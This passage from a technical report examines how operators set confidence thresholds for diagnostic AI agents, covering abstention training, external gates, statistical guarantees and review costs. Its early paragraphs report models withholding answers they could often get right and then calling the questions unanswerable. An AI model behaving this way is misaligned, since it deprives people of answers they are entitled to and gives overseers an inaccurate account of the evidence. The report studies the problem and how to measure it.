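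The word offered for abstaining made little difference. The models chose unrelated words such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often, and one model's explanation described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers asked why the models had abstained, the responses called the question unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. An engineer therefore can't assume that "the evidence doesn't settle this" in an agent's report accurately describes the evidence.

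Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked the withheld questions again. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered, but 66% is well below the models' usual accuracy on these questions, so the abstentions reflected some real difficulty. By Chow's rule, withholding such answers is sensible if an error does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. But the models withheld them when nobody had announced any penalty.

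The effect nearly disappeared on four-option multiple-choice questions. On MedQA, the models chose "Unknown" at most 2.5% of the time and lost 1.6 to 2.9 points of accuracy. This fits Handler and colleagues' finding that models given a list of options usually picked one even when all were wrong. A diagnostic agent may therefore commit too readily when it chooses from a list of diseases and abstain too readily when it judges a single claim. Bi and colleagues' data-centre agent uses the verdicts "supports", "contradicts" and "insufficient", which closely resemble true, false and unknown. Its designers would need to check how often the model returns "insufficient" when it could have answered.

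### Training a model to abstain

Training can make a model much more cautious. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods that teach a model when to say "I don't know":

- R-Tuning first finds the training questions the model gets wrong, then trains it to express uncertainty on them. The labels suit only the version of the model that produced them.
- TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns an amount the developer chooses.
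- UCPO also uses reinforcement learning, but adjusts the value of abstaining during training, because models trained with fixed rewards tend to end up with much the same coverage.

In TruthRL, the reward for abstaining should set the confidence threshold for answering. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 make answering worthwhile above probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of each of three small models, one with each reward, and tested them on three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the rewards. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, coverage should have fallen as the reward increased, but it rose from 38% with the lowest reward to 46% with the highest.

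Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried to train a model whose confidence threshold the operator could adjust afterwards. They included a threshold τ in each prompt to Qwen3-14B and scored a right answer 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention 0. This is a rescaled version of the scoring rule proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and it likewise makes answering worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above τ. They trained the model at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85.

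Before training, the model answered 79% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and got 43% of those answers wrong. The version trained on every question at all three thresholds answered 28% and got 22% of those answers wrong. But when the requested threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions it answered fell by only 2 percentage points. The share fell just as much for a control version whose training rewards ignored the requested threshold.

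Terven and colleagues identify a feature of the scoring that may contribute to this. Training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others. At a threshold of 0.65, a right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one loses 0.65. At 0.85, the scores are 0.15 and −0.85. A right answer beats a wrong one by 1 point in both cases, so the threshold affects training only when at least one of the sampled responses abstains.

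### Training for accuracy and leaving abstention to a gate

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select), which trains the model only to answer correctly instead of also teaching it when to abstain. The model gets 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. After training, a separate estimator scores each answer, and the operator sets a threshold on the score. The best estimator overall was a classifier trained on the model's activations.

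They compared this with TruthRL at equal coverage. With TruthRL's standard reward of 0 for abstaining, the average error rates over the nine combinations of model and question set were:

| Method | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|
| Original model with an external gate | 31.5% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| TAPS | 26.0% |

Most of TruthRL's benefit came from teaching the model to answer more questions correctly, which ordinary accuracy training also does. This was its advantage over the best external gate on the untrained model. Of the answers TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, about the same as the gate's 84.6%.

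Across all three abstention rewards, TAPS's error rate averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where TAPS's error rate was 5 points lower. On the other two models, TAPS was slightly worse on average. TAPS still lets the operator change coverage without retraining, which TruthRL doesn't.

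The estimator needs to be rechecked after any further training of the model. Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially for Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier held up better because the researchers retrained it on each new version of the model. An operator who updates the model but keeps the old estimator may lose that benefit.

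Terven and colleagues also tested an external gate. They trained a second copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether a proposed answer was right, then calibrated its scores on 500 other TriviaQA questions. If the calibration holds, at most 35% of the answers that pass a threshold of 0.65 should be wrong, and at most 15% of those that pass 0.85.

| Questions | Threshold | Coverage | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
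| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 41% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 21% | 11% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 15% | 46% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 4% | 34% |

On TriviaQA, the gate responded strongly to the threshold and stayed within both limits. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it still became stricter when asked but exceeded both limits. The researchers hadn't recalibrated it for the new questions. The automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong, which inflated the error rates. But even after the researchers corrected the grades they had reviewed by hand, the gate's average score on NQ-Open was still no higher than the score for always abstaining.

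### Control, cost and ease of checking

The table shows how coverage changed when researchers asked for more caution in four different ways. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they are for the same original model and questions.

| What the researchers changed | Threshold this implies | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty announced in the prompt, from 1 to 100 | 0.70 → 0.99 | 69% → 69% |
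| Reward for abstaining during training, from −0.5 to 0.5 (Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA) | 0.25 → 0.75 | 79% → 77% |
| Threshold in the prompt of a model trained to follow it | 0.65 → 0.85 | 29% → 27% |
| Threshold of an external gate | 0.65 → 0.85 | 41% → 21% |

Writing a prompt takes almost no effort, and prompting is the only one of these methods that needs neither a confidence score nor access to the model's internals. Training the model requires control of its weights, which operators of closed models don't have. It also takes longer than training a gate. In Terven and colleagues' tests on a single machine, each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours, while each run for the separate judge took less than 40 minutes. However, the judge adds a scoring step to every answer and needs examples with known answers.

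An external gate is also the easiest to check. If it applies only to the final answer, the operator can run the agent once on cases with known causes, save each diagnosis and its score, and calculate coverage and errors for any threshold from those results. If the gate also decides which branch to investigate, it changes what the agent does next, so each setting needs its own run. Each change to a prompt also needs a new run, and a trained model may need retraining as well. When the model itself abstains, it gives no diagnosis to mark right or wrong, so the operator has to ask again for a best guess, as Zong and colleagues did, to find out how many correct answers the caution prevented.

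Combining a confidence gate with prompting or training for caution can reduce the operator's control. If the prompt or training has already made the model withhold a diagnosis, the gate has nothing to score, and lowering the threshold can't restore the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues considered adding a gate to models trained to abstain and found that it could only reduce coverage further. An operator who has a usable confidence score should therefore ask the agent for its best diagnosis in every case and use the gate to choose which diagnoses to release.

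## Setting the threshold for a deployment

The same threshold has produced very different error rates with different models and cases. An operator who wants a particular error rate therefore has to measure what each setting does:

1. State the tolerated error rate.
2. Collect representative cases with known answers and run the agent on them.
3. Plot the error rate against coverage for the available thresholds.
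4. Choose a setting that stays within the limit with some room to spare.
5. Test that setting, unchanged, on fresh cases.
6. Repeat the process when the model, the tools or the mix of cases changes.

The tolerated error rate can be a share of committed answers or of all cases. At 60% coverage, an agent that gets 5% of its committed answers wrong gives a wrong answer in 3% of all cases. The choice of rate should also take volume into account. Meta's *DrP* (2025) describes a platform of automated investigation programs that runs 50,000 analyses a day. If 1% of those were wrong, engineers would receive 500 misleading results a day.

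Representative cases come from the same stream as the agent's future work and include the rare and difficult ones. A fault behind 1% of incidents has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 98. The known answers should also come from someone who hasn't seen the agent's diagnosis. If engineers just record the agent's diagnosis as the cause, the agent will seem more accurate than it is.

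### How many cases a test needs

If an agent's true error rate is 5% or more, the chance that n committed answers are all correct is at most 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 committed cases without an error show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 cases without an error.

Abstentions don't count towards these numbers. At 60% coverage, the operator needs about 98 cases in all for the 5% limit and 498 for the 1% limit. Every observed error raises the requirement:

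| Errors observed | Committed cases, 5% limit | All cases at 60% coverage | Committed cases, 1% limit | All cases at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 98 | 299 | 498 |
| 1 | 93 | 155 | 473 | 788 |
| 2 | 124 | 207 | 628 | 1,047 |
| 4 | 181 | 302 | 913 | 1,522 |

The operator has to fix the number of cases in advance. Adding cases after each failed test and testing again until the agent passes would give a bad agent many chances to pass by luck.

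The smallest test also often fails good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of completing 59 cases without an error. If the operator instead tests 181 committed cases and allows up to four errors, the same agent passes about 70% of the time.

Decision2Care made 4 errors in 269 committed diagnoses, which would satisfy the 5% limit, but meeting the 1% limit with 4 errors would take 913 diagnoses. Even the 5% result would need to be confirmed on new patients, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same patients.

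### Choosing a setting on one half and testing it on the other

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent had to work out from a patient's records whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returned one of four verdicts and a stated confidence. The gate accepted verdicts whose confidence was at or above the threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. The researchers used 375 cases to choose each threshold and the other 375 to test it.

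Their target applied to the agent and the clinicians together:

reliability = coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × reviewer accuracy

No clinicians reviewed the cases, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. A setting passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its measured reliability was at or above the target.

When the threshold was the cheapest one that met the target on the first half of the cases, only 46% of the settings met it on the second half. Searching through many thresholds favours those that happened to do well on the first half. Adding a margin of 5 percentage points to the target during the search raised the pass rate to 95%. Both pass rates cover a range of targets. The table shows four systems at a target of 76%, with the margin included.

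| System | Accuracy with no review | Sent to review | Reliability on fresh cases | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Pass |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Pass |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Fail |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Pass, by reviewing everything |

GLM-5.2 was the most accurate of the four without review and needed the least human work, but its result was too close to the target to rule out bad luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence values, none of which gave a usable threshold. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence scores separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well.

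Overall reliability can hide how many wrong verdicts pass the confidence threshold. Sonnet 5's figures imply that it committed to 264 verdicts on the fresh cases and got about 43 wrong, a selective accuracy of 84%. An operator who worries mainly about unreviewed errors would need to set a separate limit on them.

Chatrath and colleagues also warn against counting repeated runs of one case as separate cases. The same applies to related cases, because ten alerts from one outage provide much less evidence than ten unrelated failures. If a test requires 59 cases, all 59 must be independent.

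### Turning the procedure into a guarantee

If the operator fixes one threshold and then tests it on new cases, the result is sound for that threshold. Two statistical methods let the operator choose among many thresholds while keeping a formal guarantee.

The first comes from *Learn then Test* (2021), and *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets it out as an algorithm. The operator lists the candidate thresholds in advance and starts by assuming that each one's true error rate is at or above the limit. For each threshold, the operator uses the calibration cases to compute a p-value, an upper bound on the chance of seeing results this good if that assumption were true. The operator keeps the thresholds whose p-values are small enough after a correction for testing several at once, and can then pick the one with the highest coverage.

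With ten candidates, the simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by ten. Each threshold then needs a p-value of 0.005 or less, which requires at least 104 error-free committed cases instead of 59. The operator can avoid this correction by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. But the strictest threshold has the fewest committed cases, so it may fail for lack of data and leave the operator with no approved threshold.

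The choice of p-value also makes a large difference. One general formula in the algorithm is

p = exp(−2m(α − r)²)

where m is the number of cases, α is the limit and r is the observed error rate, if r is below α. For a limit of 5%, this formula requires 600 error-free cases. The exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers requires only the 59 in the table.

If the calibration cases are independent and come from the same population as future ones, there is at least a 95% chance that every threshold the operator keeps meets the limit. This holds even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated and errors don't fall steadily as the threshold rises.

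The second method, *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), is simpler to apply. The operator chooses the loosest threshold for which

(wrong answers + 1) / (all calibration cases + 1) ≤ limit

With 100 cases and a 5% limit, this allows four wrong answers. The limit applies to all cases, including those on which the agent abstains. If the agent commits to an answer in 60% of cases, up to 8.3% of those answers can be wrong within the 5% limit.

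The method requires that a stricter setting never causes a larger loss. The share of all cases that get a wrong answer meets this condition if the gate only withholds final answers. The error rate among committed answers doesn't, because it can rise with the threshold, as it did for MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano. A gate that also controls which branch the agent investigates may break the condition, since a stricter setting can send the agent to a different wrong answer. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that, without this condition, the error rate can exceed the limit by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to losses that don't meet the condition if the procedure is stable, meaning roughly that removing one calibration case hardly changes the result.

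Its guarantee is also limited because it covers only the expected error, which, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. This is why 19 calibration cases with no errors are enough to satisfy a 5% limit, since the formula then gives 1/20. If many hospitals each calibrated an agent this way, their average error rate would stay within the limit, but some of them would exceed it. Learn then Test instead limits the chance that a given hospital ends up with a threshold whose error rate is above the limit.

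Conformal risk control assumes exchangeable cases, meaning that every ordering of the calibration and future cases is equally likely. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that any trained model involved must stay fixed. A software update or a new group of patients can break these assumptions, and more calibration data from before the change will not restore them.

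### How far a fitted threshold can move

A threshold chosen from a few hundred cases can depend heavily on which cases were used. *Look Before You Restore* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on repairing damaged photographs, gives an unusually direct example. It describes an agent that predicts the probability that an editing tool will make a picture worse. A gate could block any tool whose predicted probability of harm is above a threshold, so a higher threshold here blocks fewer tools.

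The researchers fitted this threshold on five calibration sets of 215 to 229 tool uses each. They aimed for harm in at most 25% of the permitted uses, at 95% confidence:

| Calibration set | Tool uses | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 215 | None met the limit |
| 3 | 216 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 215 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 222 | 0.46 |

A tool with a predicted harm of 0.55 would pass under two of the five calibrations. Some of the variation may come from related cases, because the benchmark's training pictures were damaged versions of only 20 originals. The predictions were also poorly calibrated. In a related test, even the tool uses with the lowest predicted harm made the picture worse about 30% of the time. The researchers call the thresholds empirical references, not safety guarantees, and didn't use them in any of the agents they evaluated.

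An operator can run the same check by splitting the calibration cases in several ways and fitting the threshold to each part. If the results range from 0.46 to 0.66, an average reported to two decimal places would suggest more precision than the data support. The operator then needs more cases or a threshold from the stricter end of the range, and should test the final choice on cases not used to fit it.

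### When the evidence or the cases change

The error rate at a threshold also depends on the information the model receives. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions with different kinds of supporting evidence. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could seriously harm a patient. The last column shows how often a model chose one of these options with at least 0.80 confidence, measured by agreement among its repeated answers.

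| Evidence given to the model | Accuracy | Dangerous errors at 0.80 or above, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 8.0% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 2.3% |
| One search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 5.7% |
| Several rounds of search and reasoning | 78.1% | 8.0% |

The clinicians knew the right answer when they wrote their explanations, so the second row is a best case that operators can't expect from a deployed system. The last two rows are closer to a real choice. Replacing the single search with the more elaborate one would have raised accuracy by 2 points, but it would also have raised confident, dangerous errors by 40% at the same threshold, which an operator who tracked only accuracy would have missed.

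The errors were also concentrated in certain questions. On the 15 riskiest, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk option when they had no supporting evidence. If a deployment has a higher proportion of such cases than its calibration set, its error rate will be higher, even if the agent hasn't changed. This happened to MoBayes on a new set of simulated patients.

Not every change requires a complete repeat. Chatrath and colleagues recommend the following:

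- If only the target, the review cost or the assumed reviewer accuracy changes, the operator can recalculate the threshold from saved results.
- If the definition of a right answer changes, the operator can score the saved runs again, provided they contain the necessary information.
- If the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes, the operator has to run the agent again.

If a setting fails on the fresh cases, those cases are no longer fresh. Any revised threshold needs another set.

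A new log format or a broken query could invalidate a threshold as easily as a new model could, because it changes the data the model works from. InfoQ's *AI Root Cause Analysis Shifts from Model Reasoning to Context Engineering* reports a test by Coroot, a monitoring company, in which the leading closed models all found a simulated network fault once a program had gathered the relevant evidence for them. The test covered only one scenario, but it supports the view that many failed diagnoses start with the evidence the model receives.

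Some statistical methods can adjust for gradual change. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives more weight to calibration cases that are more relevant to the current one, such as last week's incidents. The guarantee loosens as the new cases differ more from the old. The operator still needs recent cases with known answers, so it makes sense to keep checking a random sample of the diagnoses that pass the gate.

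### The people who receive the cases

A stricter gate leaves more work for engineers. In the earlier example of 100 invented server failures, suppose an engineer needs 30 minutes for a case without a diagnosis and 15 minutes if the agent has named the right category. The gate at 0.50 leaves 10 abstentions, or 5 hours of work. The gate at 0.90 leaves 60 abstentions, or 30 hours, if the agent may give only specific answers. If the agent may also give general answers, the same gate leaves 50 of those and 10 abstentions, which take 17.5 hours if the categories are all right. That saving depends on sending each general answer to someone who can use it, such as the storage team for a "storage problem".

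Delay also does harm, and accounting for it lowers the threshold. With a 4-point penalty for an error, adding a half-point penalty for waiting lowers the threshold under Chow's rule from 0.80 to 0.70. During a large outage, a growing queue makes waiting more harmful just when the agent is abstaining most, so an operator who set the threshold on a quiet day may find it too strict.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In the audit study, Sonnet 5 met the 76% target only if reviewers were right at least 68% of the time, and another system, GPT-5.6-Luna, needed reviewers who were right 89% of the time. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases of acute respiratory failure. On the decisions the AI usually got wrong, clinicians working without it chose correctly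 62% of the time. The tasks differ, so the 62% can't replace the assumed 90%, but a gate is designed to send reviewers the harder cases, so their accuracy on those cases is worth measuring. If reviewers are right less often than the agent on the cases it withholds, raising the threshold makes the combined system worse.

In the same experiment, clinicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 50% when they saw the AI's wrong predictions. An operator therefore can't count on the user to catch an error that has passed the gate, because the wrong answer may already have influenced the user's judgement.

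Withholding the model's incorrect predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message "the model defers to you" failed to give needed treatments more often than clinicians working without AI, even though every participant had confirmed that the patient might or might not have the condition when a prediction was withheld. Jabbour and colleagues found this effect mainly among clinicians who hadn't used AI in their practice before. In respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one. A hospital would need to test abstention with its own staff and the exact message they will see before relying on it as a safeguard.

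### What production systems do

Some companies that run diagnostic agents withhold weak answers. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes an early system that searched thousands of code changes for the cause of a failure. The system withheld low-confidence answers, "sacrificing reach in favor of precision", so it gave up coverage for higher selective accuracy. In tests on past incidents, its five suggestions included the true cause 42% of the time. The post doesn't report how many answers the confidence filter removed or how accurate the remaining ones were.

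Current products can also decline to name a cause. Datadog's agent for investigating software alerts marks an investigation as inconclusive when the data can't support a defensible conclusion, according to *Investigate Issues*. The agent in Microsoft's *Deep Investigation* labels each hypothesis validated, invalidated or inconclusive. In Microsoft's example of an application using too much memory, the agent validates the hypothesis that a memory setting is wrong, rules out a recent code change because there hasn't been one, and leaves a third hypothesis inconclusive because the necessary measurements are unavailable. Neither document gives a numerical threshold or an error rate for these decisions, so a customer would have to measure both.

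Other companies show the engineer a confidence score. In an example from Grafana's *A tale of two incident responses*, the agent reports a root cause with a confidence of 0.91, along with its evidence and suggested fixes. To interpret that figure, an engineer needs to know how well calibrated the agent's scores are.

An agent can be a useful assistant even if it is wrong more often than it is right. ZenML's *AI Agents for Autonomous Incident Investigation and Mitigation in Large-Scale Infrastructure* summarises a talk by a Meta engineer. Incidents had taken nine hours on average to bring under control, and agents cut that time by more than 60%, although their first hypothesis was right only a little over 40% of the time. The wrong hypotheses still helped engineers rule out possibilities, and a threshold of 0.90 could remove many of these helpful leads. This is a second-hand account of a company's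 own results, but it shows why an operator may want a much higher threshold for closing a case than for suggesting a line of inquiry.

### Separate thresholds for different faults and consequences

An overall error rate can hide a dangerously high error rate in one group of cases. Suppose an agent commits to 90 diagnoses of common faults and gets 2 wrong, and commits to 10 diagnoses of a rare fault and gets 3 wrong. Its overall error rate is 5%, but its error rate for the rare fault is 30%. A separate threshold for the rare fault could fix this if the operator had enough cases to set it.

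There usually aren't enough cases to set a separate error limit for each disease. Each 5% limit on the error rate requires at least 59 committed cases without an error. If a disease accounts for 2% of an agent's diagnoses and coverage is 60%, a hospital would need about 4,900 patients to reach 59 committed cases. With 20 diseases, a few would probably pass or fail by luck unless the hospital also corrected for making 20 tests. In the image-restoration study, a tool needed at least 20 calibration cases to get its own threshold, and otherwise the general one applied. Twenty cases are enough to notice a very bad tool but far too few to show a low error rate.

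Grouping faults by consequence needs less data, because each group combines many faults and so reaches 59 committed cases sooner. An operator could use three groups, for example, according to whether a wrong diagnosis would waste a few minutes, interrupt a service or destroy data, and require 299 cases only where an error would be serious. But a fault with poor confidence scores can go unnoticed in its group, so someone still has to look at the individual errors.

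The groups should also reflect what the agent might miss, as in the earlier example of indigestion and a possible heart attack. For such cases, Chatrath and colleagues allow a separate limit on severe events in addition to the overall reliability target.

### Why a confident diagnosis doesn't justify an automatic repair

A threshold on the diagnosis controls how often the agent is wrong about the cause. It doesn't account for whether the proposed repair will work. If the agent is 95% sure of corrupted metadata, and repairing the filesystem succeeds in 90% of such cases, the chance of a successful repair is about 86%. Even when the diagnosis is right, the repair might erase data that nobody has backed up. Similarly, a doctor can be certain that a patient has an infection and still have to avoid the usual antibiotic because of an allergy.

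*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) separates correct diagnosis from acceptable action in its evaluation for industrial plants. In one example, a chemical reactor has lost cooling, and an AI adviser may identify the fault correctly but still recommend an action that relies on a suspect sensor, breaks a procedure, exceeds its authority or comes too late. The evaluation therefore checks the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the authority and procedure, and the predicted physical consequences separately. An action that fails any of these checks is ineligible, however well it scores on the others.

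The evaluation also counts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid actions. An adviser that hasn't found the fault can still respond well by asking for a check or handing the decision to an operator. So far, Misra and colleagues have built the evaluation's checks for only two kinds of plant equipment, and they don't present passing them as permission to run a plant automatically.

Some commercial agents already set permissions by type of action. Microsoft sorts its agent's actions into three classes. Reading logs is "safe", sending an email is "cautious", and restarting an application or changing its configuration is "destructive". In review mode, the agent needs a person's approval for destructive actions, regardless of its confidence in the diagnosis. In autonomous mode, it carries out all three classes without approval. Switching modes can therefore change the risk far more than moving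 a confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.90.

Meta's engineers also plan to extend automation based on what the agent can undo, according to ZenML. Agents began with read-only access, and the next stage allows targeted, reversible changes that don't affect the whole system. An operator can accept lower confidence in the diagnosis when the action is reversible. For example, moving traffic away from a server that might be failing does little harm if the server turns out to be healthy, and the result may help identify the cause. Wiping the server's disk would require strong evidence for the diagnosis, a working backup and authority to do it.
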